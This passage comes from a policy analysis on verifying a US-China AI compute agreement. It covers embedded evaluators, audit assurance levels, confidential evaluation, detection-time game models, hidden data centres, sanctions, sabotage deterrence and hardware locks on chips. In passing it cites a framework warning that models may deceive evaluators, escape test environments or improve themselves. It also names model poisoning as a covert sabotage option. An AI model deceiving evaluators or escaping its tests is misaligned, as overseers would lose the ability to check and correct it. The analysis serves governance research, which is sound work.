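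This gap would matter less for Daley's rule than for a safety assessment, because an evaluator can calculate the size of a run without knowing the model's architecture. But METR assesses risk, and nobody has asked it to certify to a foreign government that a laboratory declared every large run.

The terms were difficult to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared losing trade secrets and sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. In December the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories were still not giving the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

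Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some risks unreviewed.

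Attackers can also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. That loss was probably small, but a team that works inside a laboratory will be a more attractive target.

### What Washington and Beijing can already demand

In the United States, outside access to laboratories depends largely on the companies' consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, commits its signatories to working with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each could satisfy that pledge with a narrow review, since "auditor or evaluator" covers arrangements ranging from a few weeks of testing to a permanent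 team.

The US government has also tested models itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint safety research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Government testers can bring classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a private auditor lacks. But testing one model reveals little about other runs its developer may have carried out.

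State law goes further than federal law but does not require outside inspectors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes independent evaluation as an addition to what California and New York already require. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation, not yet enacted, whose five elements include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

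China's regulators have more legal power. According to Zhao, the country's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let them inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment and a filing before launch. But these duties apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trained a model only for internal or military use could probably avoid them, and releasing a model's weights for others to download may not count as offering a service to the public.

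A newer Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, identifies the risks that models will deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance and does not give outside evaluators a right to remain inside a laboratory.

Some American evaluators therefore have continuing access but no legal right to it. Chinese regulators can legally inspect developers, but no independent inspectors are there continuously. Daley's agreement would need independent inspectors in each country with both continuing access and a legal right to it. It would also have to cover runs according to their size, whether or not the developer intended to release a product.

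### How much an audit can prove

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a frontier company. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more. The cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Can it find undeclared runs? |
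|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus company statements | $300,000–600,000 | Ready | No |
| AAL-2 | Months; samples of training logs, records of compute allocation and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | No |
| AAL-3 | Several years; the internals of all models, training data and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Major ones, if the compute records are adequate |
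| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Even relatively small ones |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level would enforce Daley's rule, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-3 comes close, since an audit at that level might conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold. But the auditor still assumes that nobody has compromised the monitoring equipment, and a very sceptical government would not accept that assumption.

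The paper associates AAL-4 with a US–China agreement. This level would need several independently selected audit teams and probably government involvement, and the paper describes it as infeasible at the time of writing. The dates given for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

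METR's arrangement with Anthropic does not fit neatly into this scale. METR has continuing access, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but the architecture is withheld from it, so it lacks the full access to models that AAL-3 needs.

To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from company mergers and financial audits:

- Auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.
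- Only a "clean team" sees the most sensitive information, and its members take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.
- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so none sees everything.
- Confidentiality agreements make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies can punish those who mishandle information.
- Staff who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction wait for a cooling-off period.

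A company could misuse these protections to hide a violation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, and they want a fair process for resolving disputes. A company might let an AI system summarise its most sensitive files instead of showing them to a person.

### A test in which both sides kept secrets

Evaluating a model usually requires one side to trust the other with either the developer's model or the evaluator's questions. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a way to avoid this.

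Harack (2026) outlines the procedure in *AI Verification*. The participants first inspected the code, so each knew what it would do with their data. The code then ran on private data from more than one organisation, without either side having to show its data to the other. In such an evaluation, the developer holds the model and the evaluator holds the test questions. The computation produces the model's answers or a score, and releases only the result that both sides agreed on beforehand.

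According to Brundage and colleagues, the test used OpenMined's PySyft software and secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. An enclave is a protected area that hides data even from the machine's owner. Harack argues that code suits this work better than a human inspector because people remember what they see, while both sides can check that a program retains and transmits only what it needs to.

Harack believes companies could apply the method at scale now. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the tests have covered only small systems not in commercial use. The method also depends on the security of commercial chips, which Harack himself would not trust against a determined attack by the United States or China. It is therefore more useful for letting a domestic auditor examine a company's model than for protecting that model from a rival state.

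Such a test, like any evaluation of a finished model, cannot show how much computation was used to produce the model or whether the developer trained another one elsewhere.

### Building and testing equipment with a rival

Each government is more likely to trust a monitoring device if its own engineers helped design it. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint development makes the device easier to fit to both countries' existing machines. They assess four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

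The paper rates research on verification among the less risky areas. A device that confirms how much compute a run used does not reveal how to build a better model. The risk is greater if a method uncovers properties of a model that its developer did not know about. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper does not claim to settle which areas are best.

Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a security feature inside it, and the chip's maker and its government would want to keep that knowledge from a rival. Engineers who visit a data centre may also learn what hardware it contains and how its owner protects it. Equipment outside the chip, such as network taps, avoids some of this exposure because it does not depend on the chip's design, which is a reason to start with it.

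The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by fixing in advance which sensors an observation aircraft could carry and how much detail they could record. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. In the early 1960s the United States also shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. More complex monitoring devices will be harder to share in this way.

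A rival could also hide a backdoor in a jointly designed device and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment openly and offering large rewards for finding flaws. This would help expose faults in the design, but each side would still have to check that the device it installed matched the published version.

Joint testing can begin before governments agree on a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He considers it an imperfect model because it worked within established arms control institutions and because two decades is too long for AI verification. He proposes short testing cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, to find out what equipment detects,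 what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

One such exercise could use a small cluster of ordinary chips and a public model. Each government would secretly start some undeclared runs, and the other would try to find them with the equipment. The governments would also use honest runs to measure false alarms, and a separate team would try to infer hidden facts from the equipment's reports. If the equipment detected all 59 planted runs, the parties could be 95% confident that it would detect at least 95% of similar ones, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

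The result would apply only to violations like those in the test. A state that plants its cleverest hidden run reveals how it might cheat, and a state that finds the run reveals how good its detection is. Both therefore have reason to hold back their best methods, so the equipment may perform better in the test than in use. For sensitive tests, Daley suggests that a panel with security clearance, or one that both sides trust, should keep the methods secret and publish only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

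### What would persuade developers to cooperate

A laboratory will weigh the possible cost of inspection against the benefits. Suppose a leak of its training methods would cost it $2 billion, and admitting auditors adds a 2% chance of a leak each year. The expected loss is $40 million a year, far more than the several million dollars an AAL-3 audit might cost.

**Liability for leaks** would recover little of this. If the auditor has assets of $50 million, the laboratory can expect at most $1 million a year in compensation. Liability is still useful because an auditor that could lose everything will be more careful. **Confidentiality duties** that halved the chance of a leak would save the laboratory $20 million a year, so preventing leaks is worth much more to it than a right to sue afterwards. Neither measure works well against a foreign government, so the rival state should receive only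 narrow answers.

Equal treatment matters because a company that alone admits auditors takes on burdens its competitors avoid. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. Standard terms would also stop companies from looking for a lenient auditor. But the same duties would affect companies differently. If the same auditors visit every company, the one with the best methods has the most to lose from a leak, and a weaker competitor may benefit. An agreement between two countries would also have to bind Chinese laboratories as firmly as American ones, or the American companies would lobby against it.

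Who pays for an audit affects whether others believe its result. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund audits at AAL-3. They also propose a nonprofit that would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation; government would approve its standards. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess, and it wants governments and industry to ensure that evaluators are funded. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers.

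**Protected whistleblowing** can reveal violations that records do not show. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees at the higher levels of assurance, and rewards for disclosing unaccounted-for compute. Companies may resist because an employee reporting a violation can also disclose trade secrets. A channel that accepted specific claims, such as the date and location of an undeclared run, and sent them to a cleared domestic body would reduce this risk. But that body might suppress a report that embarrassed its own government. Letting employees report directly to the joint secretariat would solve this, though both countries would first have to agree not to treat such reports as espionage.

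**Market access** is the incentive most likely to cover a loss as large as $40 million. Governments could buy AI only from audited companies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Harack expects verified companies to win customers who would not otherwise trust them, and to spend less on compliance because one verification system could show that they meet company standards, national law and an international agreement. If confidentiality rules cut the expected loss to $20 million, the laboratory would need about $20 million in extra profit, plus the cost of the audit, to volunteer. A company whose products already sell well may not earn that much from a certificate. A company that keeps its best models for its own use would earn even less, although its training runs are among the least known to outsiders.

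## Detecting a breach in time and making it unprofitable

Good terms may bring laboratories and governments into an agreement, but any of them can still cheat after joining. The other parties need to detect a breach while they can still change the outcome, and to respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

### How likely timely detection has to be

Let T be a state's payoff if it breaches the agreement successfully, C its payoff if it complies, and P its payoff if the other side detects the breach in time and punishes it. With q as the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − q)T + qP on average. Complying is at least as good when:

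q ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a successful breach would add, and the denominator is what timely detection would take away. In a hypothetical example where T = 8, C = 5 and P = 2, q must be at least 3/6, or 0.5.

Suppose monitors have a 30% chance each month of detecting a secret run, and the other side needs one month to respond. In a four-month run, the other side can respond in time only if monitors detect the run in the first three months, so q, the chance of timely detection, is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66. In a two-month run, only the first month counts, so q is 0.30. The four-month run is worth about 4.1 to the cheat and the two-month run is worth 6.2, compared with 5 for complying, so monitoring deters only the longer run. A developer could shorten the run from four months to two by using twice as many chips.

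Any one of these changes would deter the two-month run:

- Monitors raise their monthly chance of detection from 30% to 50%.
- The other side responds immediately, so both months count and q rises to 0.51.
- The punishment becomes harsher, and P falls from 2 to −2.
- The agreement becomes more valuable to the state, and C rises from 5 to 6.2.

Only the first change requires inspectors to see more. Where parties limit access to protect their secrets, negotiators may therefore achieve more by speeding up the response to a breach than by asking for more inspections.

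Late discovery can still deter cheating. If the other side were certain to discover the run eventually and could then take 2 away from the cheat, T would fall to 6 and the required q to 0.25, so the two-month run would no longer be worthwhile. This does not work against breakout, where the cheat gains a decisive advantage before anyone can respond.

A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The one month in the example has to cover the last two tasks. Governments can shorten it by deciding in advance, as Daley proposes, what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. An automatic response would be even faster, but it would punish an honest state after a false alarm.

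### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

Gan applies this reasoning to the 36-month pause. The leader, which is six months ahead, proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If one advances and monitors discover it in time, the other can restart its own development or keep waiting.

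The payoffs rest on chosen values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then gets:

- 3.2 from a breach that its rival does not answer
- 2.5 if both comply
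- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances

The only punishment for a breach is that the rival restarts, so P is 1.0. The test gives (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 0.32, the detection probability that underlies the monitoring floor in Gan's baseline.

The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on the response window, which Gan measures as the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with the halted leader. If monitors make m findings a month on average, their chance of making at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27m to monitoring, so it will accept an m of at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

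At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. In the calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and this source disappears as the gap closes. But both countries' chip stocks keep growing during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, while research capacity doubles every year because of diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later therefore closes the same gap faster.

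| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation is worth its cost until month 18.9, just over halfway through the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but neither country would pay for it. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

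For the same reason, an agreement cannot keep one detection standard throughout. A rule that monitors must discover a breach within a year is adequate at the start. But if the follower begins cheating in month 12 and monitors discover it ten months later, they meet the rule even though the follower passed the leader more than a month before the discovery. Each review would have to decide how quickly monitors must now report, or bring forward the date on which both sides restart.

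Several changes move the last workable review date:

| Change to the baseline | Last workable review date (month) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research, and monitors verify it | 25.5 |

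Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less risky, which raises the value of complying without making a breach more attractive.

The last workable date also depends on how evenly the countries would share control after an open race. If the leader expected 55% of control instead of half, the date would fall to month 10.8, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat. Between countries with equal capability and compute, even a small secret advance puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can start only if a decisive advantage requires a fairly long lead. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but never begins if six months is enough.

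These dates are not forecasts. They depend on a speed of progress and a size of risk taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are also sensitive to the assumed danger. In the scenario itself, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, so the follower has no punishment to fear. Safety research during the pause makes restarting acceptable to the leader from month 6.1, and cooperation is then workable only until month 10.4. The finding that compute growth shortens the window is much more robust than any of the dates.

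Gan's game leaves out the security lost by revealing secrets. If that loss grew in proportion to monitoring, it would have the same effect as a higher price for monitoring. The baseline price is 27 per unit, and the agreement cannot start above 47, so the loss could add at most about three-quarters to the price before the agreement failed. A smaller loss would still make the last workable date earlier.

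Daley's declaration rule lets frontier training continue, so this problem affects it less. A secret run that would overtake a paused rival would only keep pace with one that is still training larger models. But a fixed threshold takes less time to cross as a hidden cluster grows. If the cluster doubled every six months, a run that takes four months at signing would take two months half a year later and one month after a year. In the constructed example, monitoring would deter that run at signing but not six months later, and after a year the run would finish before anyone could respond. The agreement's reviews would have to cover response times as well as the threshold.

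### How small a secret facility can be

Detection in time presupposes that someone can find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three sub-problems:

1. Preventing escape: chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work.
2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: newly made chips must all go to monitored facilities.
3. Detecting hidden capacity: monitors must find existing chips that nobody declared.

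A measure's enforcement breaking point is the compute threshold at which it stops working. Thresholds will probably have to fall as algorithms improve, so a measure that works only for very large facilities will eventually fail.

The first two sub-problems remain manageable at a lower threshold. Monitors check declared chips individually, so lowering the threshold does not make any one chip harder to check, and as a last resort they can cut the power to a whole facility. The industry that produces new chips is very concentrated. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Both conclusions assume that strict controls already exist and work as intended. Enforcement would also become more expensive as more organisations became able to break the rule.

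Hidden capacity is the sub-problem most likely to become unmanageable. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, which focus more on preventing escape than on hidden capacity. If states controlled all new chips, monitors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, but any they missed could remain hidden.

The size of a hidden site also determines how long a forbidden run takes. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the chip speed from the earlier examples. Its payoffs come from the constructed example, where q must reach 0.5 and a response takes a month.

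| H100-equivalent chips | Time to perform 10^25 operations | Outward sign if nobody conceals it | Monthly chance of detection needed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | Very large cooling equipment and power use | No chance is high enough |
| 10,000 | 1 month | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | No chance is high enough |
| 1,000 | 10 months | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8% |
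| 100 | 8 years | Almost none, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | Under 1% |

Monitors have to find the larger sites before a run starts, while workers are building them or installing the chips. The smallest sites are nearly invisible, but a run there would take eight years and be worthless by the time it finished. The hardest case for Daley's rule may be a site of about 5,000 chips. Satellites may miss it, and a run there would take only about two months, so monitors would need a 50% chance of finding it in the first month.

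The figure of 10,000 chips as the smallest reliably detectable site comes from only one open study of satellite images. An automated classifier in that study recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts. It missed the smaller ones, but the sample included only four. Such a study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 chips, but not that it is impossible below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

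Concealment could make the figure too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 chips and that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 100,000, though one would be difficult to hide. They estimate from ownership records that about a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They leave out legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen after a discovery.

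### What the other side can do about a breach

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe enforcement as changing what a cheat can expect to gain. They find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and treat severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The table compares four responses using the terms of the test, and its entries are judgements.

| Response | Effect on the test | Speed | Cost to the state that responds |
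|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Raises q for the next breach but hardly lowers P | Fast, if the cheat admits the inspectors | Small |
| Loss of chips or markets | Lowers P, and also T if it follows a late discovery | Immediate for chips hosted abroad, slow for trade | Lost exports and probable retaliation |
| Matching development | Lowers P to the value of an open race | Depends on how quickly laboratories can restart | A higher risk of catastrophe |
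| Sabotage | Lowers P, and can stop the run before it finishes | Hours to months | A risk of war |

Closer inspection is a suitable response to small or ambiguous breaches, such as a late declaration or a batch of missing chips. In *Part III* of their report on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a state that has cheated could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive checks. The extra exposure from these checks is also a penalty, and it falls most heavily on a leader with valuable methods. If the penalty is too heavy, the state will refuse the inspectors and leave the agreement.

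Export bans and tariffs take time to cause harm, so they mainly reduce what a violator can keep from a breach that is discovered late. They also affect the parties differently. Losing access to American chips would harm China less as its own chip industry grew, while the United States has to consider that China might restrict rare-earth exports in return.

Matching development looks like the most natural response because the injured side only has to stop restraining itself. In Gan's baseline, restarting gives the leader 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. The threat weakens as the race becomes more dangerous, which is a problem for an agreement meant to avoid that danger. Under Daley's rule, the threat is also weak because both countries are already free to train large models, so the injured side could do little more than stop declaring its own runs. That would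 deprive the cheating side of warning but would not reduce the advantage it had gained.

A designer could use the responses in order, starting with closer inspection and reserving the others for a proven breach or a refusal to admit inspectors. The steps have to follow one another quickly enough to stop a breach before it is complete. If each step took a month, a two-month training run would end before the third.

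### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Unlike the other responses, sabotage can prevent the cheat from getting what it wanted. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the case that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in *Superintelligence Strategy* earlier that year. The three argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival, rather than let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They believe that states could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence with the right stabilising measures. They call this system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

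*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of sabotage options. It starts with cyberattacks and model poisoning, which can covertly spoil a training run, and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. States might never have to use these options, because the threat alone could deter them from provocative projects. For this deterrence to be stable, each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing and to sabotage it. The paper treats both abilities as things that governments can improve.

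A threat of sabotage has to be reliable as well as severe. In the constructed example, suppose monitors detect a two-month run 30% of the time and any punishment short of sabotage leaves P at 2. Sabotage that left the cheat with −2 would make the run unprofitable. If it worked only half the time, P would average 0 and the required q would be 3/8, or 37.5%. Detection would fall short of that, so the run would still be profitable.

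Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a breach. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country has an adequate non-nuclear way to strike the other's programme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* says the proposal starts from the premise that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubts this premise has much less reason to risk war by attacking a data centre.

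Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in deterrence because it could slow development and give researchers time to reduce the risks. They expect this to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They also describe how deterrence could fail violently. If AI developers improved their defences until cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, states would have only missiles left, and one might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence also requires states to share certain beliefs beforehand, because a government that does not expect an attack will not hold back, however sincere the threat.

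They leave open whether deterrence is more dangerous than an unrestrained race, which also raises the risk of nuclear war.

A verification agreement would affect deterrence by sabotage in opposite ways. Declarations and inventories would help each side see what the other was doing, so mistaken attacks would become less likely. But they would also reveal where the chips are, and that kind of exposure limits monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model. Supporters of MAIM could reply that vulnerability keeps the peace, but this holds only if the vulnerability is mutual. A country with a few huge data centres has more to fear from disclosing their locations than one with many smaller sites, so it may refuse to sign.

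### Chips that refuse forbidden work

All of these responses come after a breach. Aarne and Petrie also consider preventing breaches with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology in which a secure processor accompanies each AI chip. In a verification-based agreement, the processor would only report accurately on what the chip did. In what they call a ruleset-based agreement, it would also block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a set size before the model had passed certain safety checks.

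Verification alone leaves every state with a large stock of chips that it can turn to forbidden work at any moment. Aarne and Petrie call this stock a compute overhang. If the agreement broke down, the parties could begin a rapid and dangerous race the same day. Binding rules in the chips would prevent such a sudden collapse, because the processor that enforces them would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large share of them, had signed the update. A state with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without the processor, but that would take long enough for others to notice and react.

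Despite this, Aarne and Petrie think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one that relies on binding rules enforced by the chips. A state that catches a cheat through verification can drop its own restrictions at once. With binding rules, a state that has secretly discovered how to disable them can escape its restrictions while its rivals' chips remain restricted. If it did so through a software flaw, it could quickly remove the restrictions from a very large number of chips.

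They express the argument as a condition for neither side to cheat:

value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first cheat's chance of winning < 1

If the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first party to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Suppose quick detection keeps that chance at 60% under verification, while a secret flaw raises it to 85% under binding rules. Cheating is then worth about 0.81 under verification and 1.15 under binding rules, so only the verification agreement holds. The 60% and 85% are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which they acknowledge may understate the temptation to cheat.

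Binding rules would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking out of an agreement, since no response would be fast enough. Aarne and Petrie did not consider this plausible in 2025.

If rule updates expire and need every party's signature, one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A government that had already freed its own chips from the rules would have a strong reason to do so. Letting any single party extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for its own data centres. Requiring several signatures makes that harder, but it also makes it easier for a small group to block an extension.

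Abuse within a country is a separate danger. Some designs would let a government issue an operating licence for each chip. It could then disable missing chips, which would help rebuild confidence after a suspected diversion, but it could also switch off the computers of a company or critic it disliked. Aarne and Petrie would limit the technology to specialised AI chips and guarantee that small clusters could always run any computation. They expect that guarantee to be very hard to build into early versions.

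A chip also cannot judge purpose, so rules about misuse would still need human investigation.

Daley's rule is better suited to hardware enforcement than most rules, because it concerns the size of a run and whether someone declared it. A lock on each chip could keep it out of any run above the threshold until it received a signed receipt for the declaration. If the joint secretariat's computers issued receipts automatically, neither government could veto the other's training by withholding one. Someone would still have to protect those computers from both governments, and a developer could try to disguise one large run as several small ones. Chips made before the agreement would have no such lock, so inspectors would have to keep counting them and checking their use.
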